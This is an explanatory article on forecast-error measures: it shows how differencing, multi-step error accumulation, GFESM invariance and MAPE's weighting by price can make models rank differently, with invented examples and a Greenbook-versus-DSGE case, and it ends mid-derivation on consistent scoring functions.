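# Why errors on price changes and percentage errors on prices can rank forecasting models differently

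## Prices, price changes and the three error measures

Forecasters often compare price forecasts with actual prices using three error measures: the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Many fit their models to the change in price from one period to the next and rebuild the price afterwards. They may then report RMSE and MAE on the changes and MAPE on the rebuilt prices. The two kinds of measure can rank the models differently, even though both are calculated from the same forecasts.

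Here is an invented case. Two models forecast the quarter-end price of a share over four quarters, with these results:

| | RMSE on price changes (dollars) | MAE on price changes (dollars) | MAPE on prices (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.91 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| Model B | 5.05 | 4.00 | 5.13 |

Model A has lower errors than model B in the first two columns but a higher error in the third. The arithmetic is correct. The reason for forecasting price changes helps explain why the rankings differ.

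### Why forecasters use changes and logarithms

The *level* of a series is its value, here the price, and levels are awkward to model. In *Linear Nonstationary Models*, a chapter of their textbook on time series, Box, Jenkins and Reinsel observe that stock prices behave as though they had no fixed mean, even though different stretches of the series are similar apart from their height. The average of past prices therefore predicts future prices poorly, and more data may not help. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* points out that if a series keeps rising, the sample mean grows with the length of the sample and always underestimates the future mean.

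The usual remedy is to subtract from each price the one before it, which gives the *increment*, or first difference:

$$d_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$$

where $P_t$ is the price in period $t$. A share that goes from 40 to 50 dollars has an increment of 10. The increments of a drifting price often do have a roughly constant mean and variance. Statisticians call a series *stationary* when its statistical properties stay constant over time, and most of their forecasting methods assume that some transformation will make the data approximately so.

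In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) skipped this step and fitted machine-learning models to the raw levels of a rising series. The predictions became considerably worse once the series rose above the range of the training data. They also object to papers that credit ARIMA, a classic family of statistical models, with a special ability to handle such series. ARIMA handles them only by differencing the data first, which anyone can do for any model.

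Differencing does not make a price predictable. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated a random walk, a series whose changes are pure noise, and trained three models on the differenced data. The RMSE was 1.01 for a random forest, 1.00 for a support vector machine and 0.98 for a neural network. The no-change forecast, which repeats the last known price, had an RMSE of 0.96. It always predicts a change of zero, and no method can do better on a random walk except by luck.

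Increments have a weakness of their own. A share that typically moves by 2 percent a day moves 80 cents when it trades at 40 dollars and 2 dollars when it trades at 100, so the increments spread out as the price rises. Taking logarithms before differencing deals with this. The result is the *log return*:

$$r_t = \ln P_t - \ln P_{t-1}$$

The log return for the move from 40 to 50 dollars is $\ln(50/40) = 0.223$, while the ordinary percentage change is 25 percent. Duke University's *The logarithm transformation* describes the two measures as almost exactly the same for changes of up to 5 percent in either direction and still very close up to 20 percent. For large moves, log returns have the advantage that halving a price and doubling it cancel out, since they give −0.693 and +0.693. The same notes describe a random walk in the logarithm of the price as the default forecasting model for stock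 prices.

### Forecasts and their errors

A *point forecast* is a single number that summarizes the *predictive distribution*, the probabilities that a forecaster gives to all possible outcomes. The forecaster usually intends it as the mean or median of that distribution. The *forecast origin* is the last date whose value the forecaster knows, and the *horizon* is the number of periods from the origin to the date being forecast. A forecast of Wednesday's closing price that uses prices up to Friday's close has a horizon of three trading days.

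An evaluation can forecast a range of dates from a fixed origin or move the origin forward as each new price arrives. This choice affects the error of even the simplest method, the no-change forecast. On one monthly series, Hewamalage and colleagues found that its RMSE was 37.10 with a fixed origin and 31.23 with a rolling one. Readers therefore need to know the horizon to interpret a results table.

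In the invented case, the origin moves forward each quarter and the horizon is always one quarter. The share price was 50 dollars before the first forecast. An error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low.

| Quarter | Last known price | Actual price | Actual increment | A's forecast increment | B's forecast increment | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
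| 1 | 50 | 40 | −10 | −6 | −9 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | +10 | +5 | +9 | +5 | +1 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | +30 | +26 | +22 | +4 | +8 |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | +20 | +22 | +14 | −2 | +6 |

Write $y_i$ for an actual value, which may be a price or an increment, $e_i$ for the error of its forecast, and $n$ for the number of forecasts. RMSE squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the root:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

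For model A that is $\sqrt{(16+25+16+4)/4} = \sqrt{15.25} = 3.91$ dollars. MAE drops the signs and averages:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i|$$

For model A, $(4+5+4+2)/4 = 3.75$ dollars. MAPE divides each error by the actual value before averaging:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\frac{e_i}{y_i}\right|$$

Model A's percentage errors on the four prices are 4/40, 5/50, 4/80 and 2/100, or 10, 10, 5 and 2 percent, which average 6.75 percent. Model B's are 2.5, 2, 10 and 6 percent, which average 5.125 percent.

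RMSE and MAE are in the units of the data, which is the main reason to report a percentage error alongside them. An MAE of 3.75 dollars would be poor for a ten-dollar share and good for a thousand-dollar one. When a comparison pools many series, those with large values can determine the result by themselves. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes such a case from the M-competition, a forecasting contest on 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner had called a Bayesian method the most accurate entry because it had the lowest RMSE. Chris Chatfield reexamined the data and showed that five series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect. MAPE has no units, and Armstrong and Collopy describe it as perhaps the most widely used unit-free measure.

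### Why nobody should compute MAPE on increments

The first results table omits MAPE on the price changes. That column would allow a like-for-like comparison, but it would divide each error by the actual price change, which can be tiny or zero. Suppose a share closes at 100.00 dollars one day and 100.01 the next, and the model forecast an increase of 51 cents. The error is 50 cents, which is half a percent of the price but 5,000 percent of the change. If the price had not moved at all, the percentage error would be infinite, and so would the average for the whole sample.

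Real price series include periods with no change. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) used the monthly log returns of the Walt Disney Corporation as one of their three test series. The returns include exact zeros as well as negative values, and several standard measures came out infinite or undefined. For example, a forecast of zero for a return of zero is perfect, but its percentage error is zero divided by zero. Hyndman and Koehler stress that the series is not unusual.

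According to teaching slides from DHIS2, a health-data platform, MAPE requires every value to lie well above zero on a scale with a natural zero. Share prices normally meet this condition, but price changes and log returns do not, because they change sign and cluster around zero. Hewamalage and colleagues still found published work that applies MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, the range in which nearly all daily log returns lie. A forecaster who wants a percentage error therefore calculates it on prices, and the results table ends up with two kinds of measure on two different series.

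### One step ahead, the errors are the same

It would be natural to blame the switch between series for the reversal. At a horizon of one period that explanation fails, and the proof takes two lines. Let $\hat d_{t+1}$ be the forecast of the next increment, made when the price $P_t$ is known. The forecaster rebuilds the price by adding the two:

$$\hat P_{t+1} = P_t + \hat d_{t+1}$$

The actual price is also the last price plus an increment, $P_{t+1} = P_t + d_{t+1}$. Subtract one from the other and the last price drops out:

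$$P_{t+1} - \hat P_{t+1} = (P_t + d_{t+1}) - (P_t + \hat d_{t+1}) = d_{t+1} - \hat d_{t+1}$$

On each date, the error on the price equals the error on the price change, including its sign. Model A's rebuilt prices are 44, 45, 76 and 102 dollars and the actual prices are 40, 50, 80 and 100, so the errors are −4, +5, +4 and −2, as before. Its RMSE on prices is therefore 3.91 and its MAE 3.75, the same as on price changes. Any other measure that uses only the errors is also the same for both, so differencing alone cannot reverse how such a measure ranks one-step forecasts.

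The identity holds only if the forecaster adds the predicted increment to the actual last price and both averages cover the same dates. If a table shows different one-step RMSEs for prices and increments, one of these conditions has failed or the units don't match. For instance, someone may have added the predicted increment to the previous forecast price instead of the actual one, or left the increments in standardized units.

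A model of the price can also be rewritten as a model of the increment. Take a regression of the price on the previous price, $P_t = a + bP_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the part left unexplained. Subtracting $P_{t-1}$ from both sides gives $d_t = a + (b-1)P_{t-1} + u_t$, a regression of the increment on the previous price with the same unexplained part. Least squares gives the same fit either way. In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Hendry (2008) makes the general point that forecasts from linear systems do not depend on which version the forecaster estimates, although some measures of their accuracy do.

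One of those measures is $R^2$, the share of a series' variance that the forecasts account for. Hendry notes that switching from levels to increments leaves one-step mean squared errors unchanged but changes $R^2$. This happens because $R^2$ compares the squared errors with the variance of the series, which differs between levels and increments. Model A's squared errors sum to 61. The squared deviations of the four prices from their mean sum to 2,275 and those of the four increments to 875, so $R^2$ is 0.97 on prices and 0.93 on increments. The gap is much wider for a long random walk. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that $R^2$ on the levels can come close to 1 when there is nothing to predict, just because each forecast follows the last price.

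The identity also holds when both the price and the return are in logarithms. By the same subtraction, the one-step-ahead error in the log price equals the error in the log return. This equality does not determine the error in dollars.

### What can reverse the ranking

The first of the three remaining possible causes is a horizon longer than one period. Two periods ahead, the forecaster adds the second forecast increment to a price that is itself a forecast, so the errors on the two increments add up, and a model with smaller errors on each increment can still end further from the price. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, showed that even when mean squared error is used for both comparisons, one method can beat its rivals on levels and lose to one of them on differences.

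Dividing by the price can reverse a ranking at any horizon, because a one-dollar error then counts two and a half times as much at a price of 40 dollars as at 100. The remaining cause is the *back-transformation*, which converts a forecast of a difference or logarithm into a forecast of the price. For plain increments, this is an addition, which leaves the error unchanged one step ahead. Log returns require an exponential, which rescales the errors, and a forecast of the mean log return may not convert to a forecast of the mean price.

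In the invented example, the horizon is always one quarter and neither model uses logarithms, so only the division by price can make the rankings differ. Model B made its two large errors when the share price was 80 and 100 dollars, and was nearly right when it was 40 and 50 dollars.

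## Forecasting several steps ahead: how errors on price changes add up

One step ahead, the error on the price is the same as the error on the increment. Further ahead, the forecaster reaches the price by adding several forecast increments to the last known price, and the error on each of them goes into the total. Write $t$ for the forecast origin, $h$ for the horizon and $u_j$ for the error on the increment $j$ periods after the origin. The forecast price is

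$$\hat P_{t+h} = P_t + \hat d_{t+1} + \hat d_{t+2} + \dots + \hat d_{t+h}$$

The actual price is the same sum with the actual increments in place of the forecasts. Subtracting one from the other removes $P_t$ and leaves

$$P_{t+h} - \hat P_{t+h} = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_h$$

The error in a forecast price is the running total of the errors in the forecast price changes, so it depends heavily on whether those errors have the same sign. Suppose two models, C and D, forecast a share price over the next four days from the same starting price. C's forecast changes are one dollar too low every day. D's alternate between two dollars too low and two dollars too high.

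| Day | C's increment error | D's increment error | C's price error | D's price error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| **RMSE** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.74 | 1.41 |
| **MAE** | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

C has half of D's RMSE on increments and nearly twice D's RMSE on prices. MAE reverses too. No percentage or logarithm is involved.

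Errors that cancel, like D's, arise when a model gets the size of a move right but the date wrong. Suppose a share price jumps by 5 dollars on the third of four days and otherwise stays the same. One model forecasts the jump a day early, and the no-change forecast misses it. The early model has two increment errors, −5 and +5, but only one price error, because its price is right from the third day on. The no-change forecast has one increment error of 5, which leaves its price 5 dollars too low on the third and fourth days. The early model therefore has the higher RMSE on increments (3.54 against 2.50) but the lower RMSE on prices (2.50 against 3.54).

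### Variances, covariances and bias

Over many forecast origins, the mean squared price error at horizon $h$ has three components. Write $b_j$ for the bias of the $j$-th increment forecast, meaning the average of $u_j$. Then

$$E\left[(u_1+\dots+u_h)^2\right] = \sum_{j=1}^{h}\operatorname{Var}(u_j) + 2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(u_i,u_j) + \left(\sum_{j=1}^{h} b_j\right)^2$$

The mean squared error on increments does not include the covariances between increment errors. If these errors are unbiased, uncorrelated and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared price error at horizon $h$ is $h\sigma^2$, so the price RMSE doubles when the horizon is four times as long. Positive covariances make the price RMSE grow faster with the horizon, and negative ones make it grow more slowly.

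A constant bias $b$ in the forecast increments becomes a bias of $hb$ in the price forecast $h$ steps ahead, and its square grows with $h^2$. For example, a model might have daily increment errors with a standard deviation of 1 dollar, a bias of 10 cents and no correlation between days. The bias contributes only 0.01 of the mean squared increment error of 1.01. It contributes 4 of the mean squared price error of 24 at twenty days, and 100 of 200 at a hundred days. A rival model with no bias but a standard deviation of 1.05 dollars has a higher mean squared increment error, 1.10, yet its price forecasts are better from the eleventh day on.

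Errors can be correlated even when the model is correct. Suppose each increment equals half the previous one plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and the forecaster knows this rule exactly. Neither day's noise can be predicted at the origin, so the error on the first increment is the first day's noise, and the error on the second is the second day's noise plus half of the first day's. The variances are 1 and 1.25 and the covariance is 0.5, so the price error two days ahead has a variance of $1 + 1.25 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3.25$, which is the lowest mean squared error any forecast from that origin can have.

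### Which change the table reports

"Error on the price change, four days ahead" can mean the error on the fourth day's increment alone, $u_4$, or the error on the whole change since the origin, $P_{t+4} - P_t$. The actual and forecast changes both start from the known price $P_t$, so the error on the whole change is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4$, the same as the error on the price. RMSE and MAE on whole changes therefore match those on prices at the same horizon, and only the one-period increments can produce a different ranking. For example, C's error is 1 on the fourth increment and 4 on the four-day change.

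People who forecast prices and then difference the forecasts can subtract either the actual last price or the model's own value for that date from the first forecast. Hendry points out that subtracting the actual price adds an *intercept correction*, an adjustment that sets the model back on track and often markedly improves the forecasts. Two analysts who choose differently can therefore report different errors on price changes for the same model.

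### Averages over horizons

Long horizons dominate an average of price errors. C's squared price errors are 1, 4, 9 and 16, so the fourth day accounts for more than half of the total. In a twelve-month forecast whose increment errors are unbiased, uncorrelated and of equal variance, the last six months account for 73 percent of the summed squared price errors. If the errors are purely a constant bias, the share is 86 percent. The share is lower for MAE, at 63 percent when the increment errors are unbiased and normally distributed. An average over the twelve increments would give each month the same influence.

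The early increments still matter a great deal, because the first increment's error is part of all twelve price errors and the last increment's error is part of only one. For unbiased, uncorrelated errors over $H$ periods, the average mean squared price error is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}(H-j+1)\operatorname{Var}(u_j)$$

A model that forecasts the first few price changes well and the later ones poorly can therefore rank below another model on price-change errors but above it on price errors, even if its errors have no bias or correlation.

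Long horizons can also hide a real difference between models. In *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1996; journal version 1998) studied *cointegrated* series. Each series wanders without limit, but some combination of them does not, as with spot and forward prices that stay close together. Many economists believed that building this link into a model would improve its long-horizon forecasts. Christoffersen and Diebold found no long-horizon gain by the usual measure, the ratio of summed mean squared errors on the levels.

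Their simplest example shows why. One series is a random walk, and the other equals the first plus temporary noise. If the noise and the steps of the random walk both have a variance of 1, the mean squared errors on the two levels $h$ steps ahead sum to $2h + 1$ for the joint model and $2h + 1.62$ for separate models of each series. The difference stays at 0.62 while the totals grow with the horizon, so the separate models are 21 percent worse one step ahead, 3 percent worse at ten steps and less than 1 percent worse at fifty. For forecasts of the gap between the two series, the separate models have a 62 percent higher mean squared error than the joint model at every horizon.

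Christoffersen and Diebold propose a measure that combines the error on the gap with the error on one-period changes in the random walk. By that measure, the separate models are 31 percent worse at every horizon. The choice of measure also matters when the forecaster has to estimate the models. In simulations with samples of 100 observations, a joint model of the differenced series matched the cointegrated model on levels at long horizons, but did worse on the proposed measure at all horizons. A model fitted to the undifferenced levels did increasingly badly as the horizon grew. Christoffersen and Diebold attribute this to the lack of differencing rather than to the missing link between the series.

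### A measure that stays the same

Rewriting a linear model of prices as a model of price changes does not alter its forecasts, and Hendry notes that this also holds for estimated models if the rewriting does not affect the estimation method, as with maximum likelihood. But mean squared errors more than one step ahead depend on whether the analyst evaluates forecasts of prices or of price changes. Clements and Hendry showed that rankings could reverse between levels and differences, and that the best method on levels could also lose to other rivals on cointegrating and other combinations of the variables.

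They therefore examined a measure that the rewriting leaves unchanged, the *generalized forecast error second moment*, or GFESM. For a single price, GFESM is the determinant $|\Phi|$ of a square matrix with one row and one column for each horizon from 1 to $H$. Each entry of $\Phi$ is the product of the errors at two horizons from the same origin, averaged over all origins. The diagonal holds the mean squared error at each horizon, and the other entries measure how errors at different horizons move together. An ordinary average over horizons uses only the diagonal. A lower GFESM is better.

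For two steps, adding up the increment errors amounts to multiplying them by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ u_1+u_2 \end{pmatrix} = L\begin{pmatrix} u_1 \\ u_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If $\Phi_d$ is the matrix for increments, the matrix for prices is $\Phi_P = L\,\Phi_d\,L'$, where $L'$ is the transpose of $L$. $L$ has zeros above its diagonal, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which is 1, and $L'$ has the same determinant. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so $|\Phi_P| = |\Phi_d|$ for any number of steps.

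Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, extend the argument to changes of units. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies every model's GFESM by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same under other fixed linear transformations, such as the one between log returns and log prices. It can change when an exponential turns log prices into dollars, or when errors are expressed as percentages, since the actual price that divides the error differs from one origin to the next. GFESM can therefore prevent reversals caused by the accumulation of errors, but not those from the other two causes.

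### What GFESM rewards

Suppose C and D make unbiased forecasts two days ahead from many origins. C's errors on the two daily price changes each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. D's each have a variance of 1.5, and their correlation is −0.5, so their covariance is −0.75. The mean squared price error on the second day is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8 = 3.6$ for C and $1.5 + 1.5 - 2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$ for D.

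| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on each increment | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean squared price error, day 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean squared price error, day 2 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Average mean squared price error | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| GFESM from increments | 0.36 | 1.69 |
| GFESM from prices | 0.36 | 1.69 |

C's GFESM comes from these two determinants:

$$|\Phi_d| = \begin{vmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{vmatrix} = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36, \qquad |\Phi_P| = \begin{vmatrix} 1 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 3.6 \end{vmatrix} = 3.6 - 3.24 = 0.36$$

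The measure is the same for both versions, as promised, and it favors the model with the worse average price error.

This is because the determinant multiplies the first day's mean squared error by the part of the second day's that the first error cannot predict. For C's increments, this is $1 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.36$. Most of C's second error repeats the first, and GFESM gives the repeated part little weight. For D, the result is $1.5 \times 1.5 \times (1 - 0.5^2) = 1.69$. But a trader who must act at the origin does not yet know the first error, so cannot use it to correct the second.

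### The objections to GFESM

Armstrong and Fildes made three objections to the case for GFESM in *Correspondence On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods* (1995). They argued that basing the case on GFESM's stable rankings ignores other important criteria. They also found no obvious relationship between Clements and Hendry's simulations and real data. Finally, they argued that earlier empirical work had shown mean squared error to be unsuitable for comparing methods, which undermined GFESM because it builds on mean squared error.

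The two-day example supports their first objection for anyone who needs the price on particular dates. Such a user wants D, so a consistent GFESM ranking that favors C does not help. Hendry himself calls invariance useful but "not compelling", and notes that forecasters often report several measures.

GFESM is more relevant to a user who needs the joint distribution of the whole price path. If the errors are normally distributed, the region that contains both days' errors with a given probability has an area proportional to the square root of GFESM. C's region is less than half the size of D's, so simulations that include the correlations between errors would produce a more tightly confined set of price paths with C. For a product whose payoff depends on both days' prices, that may matter more than a smaller error on each date. GFESM is also the same for prices and increments, so an analyst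 can't choose between the two to favor a preferred model.

The complaint about simulations is somewhat weaker now, since Hendry and Martinez list seventeen studies from 1995 to 2013 that applied GFESM. The complaint about squared errors still holds, because a few very large errors can dominate a determinant of squared errors and their products, just as they can dominate RMSE. Invariance does not prevent this.

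Econometricians also raised criticisms. Twelve of them, Baillie, Diebold and colleagues (1993), published a commentary with the same title as the original article, *On the Limitations of Comparing Mean Square Forecast Errors*. Hendry and Martinez report that Robert Engle, one of the twelve, argued that GFESM gives more weight to one-step errors than other measures do. The earlier example, in which half of each increment carries over into the next, illustrates this. Its GFESM over two days is $1 \times 1.25 - 0.5^2 = 1$, the same as if nothing carried over. In general, when the forecaster knows the true model and the noise has a constant variance, the variance of the one-step errors alone determines GFESM.

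Defenders of GFESM answered that this result fails once forecasters have to estimate their models or the variance changes over time. Hendry and Martinez add that when everything is known, the sum of mean squared errors also depends on the one-step errors. That is true, but the sum still reflects how those errors build up over the horizon, which GFESM does not.

Bias is a more practical problem. Over twenty days, the earlier model with a 10-cent daily bias has a GFESM of 1.2, compared with 7.0 for the unbiased model. GFESM therefore ranks the biased model well ahead, even though that model's price errors are larger from the eleventh day on. Similarly, in the simulations in *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy* (Martinez, 2017), a test based on GFESM was worse than existing tests at detecting differences in bias, but better at detecting differences in variance and in the correlation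 of errors across horizons. Martinez explains that a bias shared by several horizons also raises the covariances between their errors, which offsets part of the bias's effect on the determinant.

GFESM also requires a lot of data. For a single price, the determinant is zero whenever there are fewer origins than horizons, however good the model is. For several variables, the number of origins must at least equal the number of variables times the number of horizons. Hendry and Martinez simulated two variables over four horizons with only six origins, and the standard estimate was 0 when the true value was 1.21. Estimates are still too low when the number of origins is just above the minimum. One of the published studies had exactly ten origins for ten combinations of variable and horizon. Hendry and Martinez offer an alternative estimator that stays above zero in small samples, but it gives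 up exact invariance, the property that motivated GFESM.

### Point by point or as a path: the Greenbook forecasts

Martinez also applied the measure to real forecasts. He compared the Federal Reserve Board staff's forecasts, published in the Greenbook, with those from four DSGE models (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which derive the behavior of the economy from assumptions about households and firms). The comparison covered real GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate (the Fed's main policy interest rate) from the last quarter of 1985 to the last quarter of 2000. It used one set of forecasts per quarter, with horizons of one to four quarters. Martinez took the actual values for each quarter from the Greenbook published two quarters later.

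For the accuracy of individual forecasts, Martinez calculated RMSE at each horizon. For the accuracy of the path, he took a root of GFESM that puts it on a scale similar to RMSE. The results for the Greenbook and for a small DSGE model by Del Negro and Schorfheide were as follows, with the DSGE model using data up to the previous quarter:

| | Greenbook, 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 quarters ahead | DSGE model, 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 quarters ahead | Greenbook, path | DSGE model, path |
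|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.13 / 2.08 / 2.24 / 2.23 | 2.13 / 2.20 / 2.21 / 2.21 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Inflation | 0.71 / 0.72 / 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.86 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.32 / 0.65 / 0.92 / 1.21 | 0.98 / 1.27 / 1.49 / 1.63 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| All three together | 0.77 / 0.92 / 1.11 / 1.22 | 1.22 / 1.32 / 1.37 / 1.48 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The last row also uses determinants at each single horizon, to allow for correlation between the three variables. By that measure, the Greenbook is better at every horizon, but the DSGE model is better over the whole path.

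This reversal comes from GDP growth. The two sets of RMSEs are almost the same, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.33 must come from how errors in different quarters move together. If errors at different horizons had been unrelated, both path figures would have been about 2.2. The DSGE model's figure is much lower because its errors largely repeated one another, like C's. This does not mean that the model followed the ups and downs of growth more closely, and Martinez observes that its GDP forecasts stayed close to the long-run average, while the Greenbook's captured some of the movement.

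The statistical evidence for the reversal is modest. Martinez reports that if the two forecasters were equally accurate, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.048 for all three variables together and 0.040 for GDP growth alone. These probabilities are one-tailed, and a two-tailed test, which does not assume in advance which forecaster is better, doubles them to about 0.10 and 0.08. The interest rate comparison also calls for caution because the Greenbook's interest rates were assumptions on which the staff based their other forecasts.

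Martinez also evaluated a second set of DSGE forecasts. The economist Maik Wolters generated both sets, but started this one from the Greenbook's estimates for the current quarter. This generally lowered the models' RMSEs, but generally worsened their path accuracy for GDP growth and inflation. The Del Negro and Schorfheide model's one-quarter RMSE for GDP growth fell from 2.13 to 2.08, while its path figure rose from 0.33 to 0.52. The Greenbook's current-quarter estimates of GDP growth were more biased than that model's own (0.72 against 0.44), but their errors varied less (a standard deviation of 1.46 against 2.06).

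GDP growth is a change in the level of GDP, so growth errors that persist from quarter to quarter add up in the level. A forecaster who needed the level a year ahead would have to add up these errors before preferring the DSGE model for its low GFESM.

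## What squared, absolute and percentage errors each reward

For a one-step-ahead forecast, the error on the price equals the error on the price change. MAPE can still rank two models differently from RMSE and MAE, because it divides each error by the actual price. The same error therefore counts for more when the price is low, and a forecaster unsure of the price can improve the expected score by forecasting low.

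### Errors at low prices count for more

Suppose models E and F each forecast a share price one step ahead on four occasions. The price turns out to be 10 dollars on two of them and 100 dollars on the other two. Only the size of each error matters here.

| Actual price | E's error | F's error | E's percentage error | F's percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
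| 100 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **RMSE** | 2.92 | 2.00 | | |
| **MAE** | 2.50 | 2.00 | | |
| **MAPE** | | | 7 | 11 |

F wins on RMSE and MAE, whether the analyst computes them on prices or on increments, and E wins on MAPE. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, rewrites MAPE in a way that makes the cause visible:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{y_i}\,|e_i|$$

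MAPE weights each absolute error by one over the actual price. F's two errors at the low price account for 40 of the 44 percentage points that go into its average.

An average of products equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

$$\frac{\text{MAPE}}{100} = \text{MAE}\times\overline{\left(\frac{1}{y}\right)} + \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{1}{y},\,|e|\right)$$

where the bar denotes an average over dates. Both models face the same prices, so the average of $1/y$ is 0.055 for both. Without the covariance, E's MAPE would be 13.75 percent and F's 11 percent, the same order as their MAEs. F's errors are all the same size, which makes its covariance zero. E's errors are smaller when the price is low, and the covariance takes 6.75 points off its MAPE. In the four-quarter example at the start, the covariance takes 1.6 points off model B's MAPE and adds 0.4 to model A's, which is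 enough to reverse their order.

MAE and MAPE can therefore disagree only if the size of at least one model's errors varies with the price. They also need a price that moves. If all the actual prices lie between $m$ and $M$, then

$$\frac{\text{MAE}}{M} \le \frac{\text{MAPE}}{100} \le \frac{\text{MAE}}{m}$$

So when one model's MAE is more than $M/m$ times the other's, its MAPE is higher too. For a share that stays between 95 and 105 dollars, $M/m$ is 1.105, so a model whose MAE is more than 10.5 percent higher must also have the higher MAPE. With E and F, the price varies tenfold and the gap in MAE is only 25 percent, so MAPE can rank them differently. At a constant price, MAPE is MAE divided by a constant, so the two measures rank models the same way. RMSE can still disagree with both, since squaring gives large errors extra weight at any price.

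The weights vary a great deal in electricity markets because the price can fall close to zero. *Revisiting Day-ahead Electricity Price* (2024) observes that periods of low prices usually dominate MAPE in these markets, whatever the absolute errors, and that this makes the measure uninformative. An error of 3 euros is 150 percent of a price of 2 euros and 5 percent of a price of 60 euros, but someone who buys the same quantity at both times loses the same amount of money. More generally, according to the paper, costs and profits in most electricity trading depend linearly on the forecasting error.

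Errors in dollars also tend to give more weight to periods when the price is high. Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios point out in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* that mean squared error neglects how a series behaves at its smaller values. If a model's typical error is 2 percent of the price, its error at 100 dollars counts a hundred times as much as its error at 10 dollars in mean squared error, ten times as much in MAE and the same in MAPE. For a share that rose tenfold over the sample, RMSE therefore mostly reflects the model's errors in the later years.

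### Targets and consistent losses

Percentage errors weight dates unequally only when the price differs between dates. They encourage low forecasts even for a single date, because the forecaster does not know which price will occur. Suppose tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 dollars.

| Forecast | Root of expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
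|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| 100 | 40.8 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| 150 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 83.3 |

The mean and the median are both 100, so a forecast of 100 is best on squared and absolute error, but a forecast of 50 is better on percentage error. For prices of 50, 100 and 150, a forecast of 50 misses by 0, 50 and 66.7 percent, while a forecast of 100 misses by 100, 0 and 33.3 percent. If today's price is 100, the no-change forecast therefore has a worse expected MAPE than a forecast that the share will lose half its value.

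To say what went wrong, it helps to separate what a forecaster believes from the number the forecaster reports. The *target* is the feature of the predictive distribution that the point forecast is meant to be, such as its mean. A loss is *consistent* for a target if reporting the target gives the lowest expected loss. Gneiting (2009; journal version 2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, writes the condition as

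$$E[S(t,Y)] \le E[S(x,Y)]$$

where $S$ is the loss, $Y$ the unknown outcome, $t$ the target and $x$ any other forecast. The inequality must hold for every predictive distribution under consideration. If only the target reaches the minimum, the loss is *strictly* consistent.

Squared error is consistent for the mean. Write $\mu$ for the mean of $Y$. The expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is

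$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu-x)^2$$

The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the best choice is $x=\mu$.

Forecasting the median minimizes the expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by one cent adds a cent to the error for every outcome below the forecast and subtracts a cent for every outcome above it. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above the forecast, which is the case until the forecast reaches the median.

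The same argument applies to percentage error, except that each cent of error is weighted by $1/y$, where $y$ is the actual price. Moving the forecast stops reducing the expected error when the outcomes below it and the outcomes above it have equal totals of probability divided by price. That point is the median of a distribution whose density is proportional to $p(y)/y$, where $p(y)$ is the forecaster's own density. In the three-price example, dividing each probability of one third by its price and rescaling the results to sum to one gives 6/11 for 50 dollars, 3/11 for 100 and 2/11 for 150. The median is 50 dollars because it has more than half the weight.

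Gneiting proved a general version. Multiply any consistent loss by a weight $w(y)$ that depends only on the outcome, and the expected loss becomes

$$\int w(y)\,S(x,y)\,p(y)\,dy = c\int S(x,y)\,p_w(y)\,dy, \qquad p_w(y) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{c}$$

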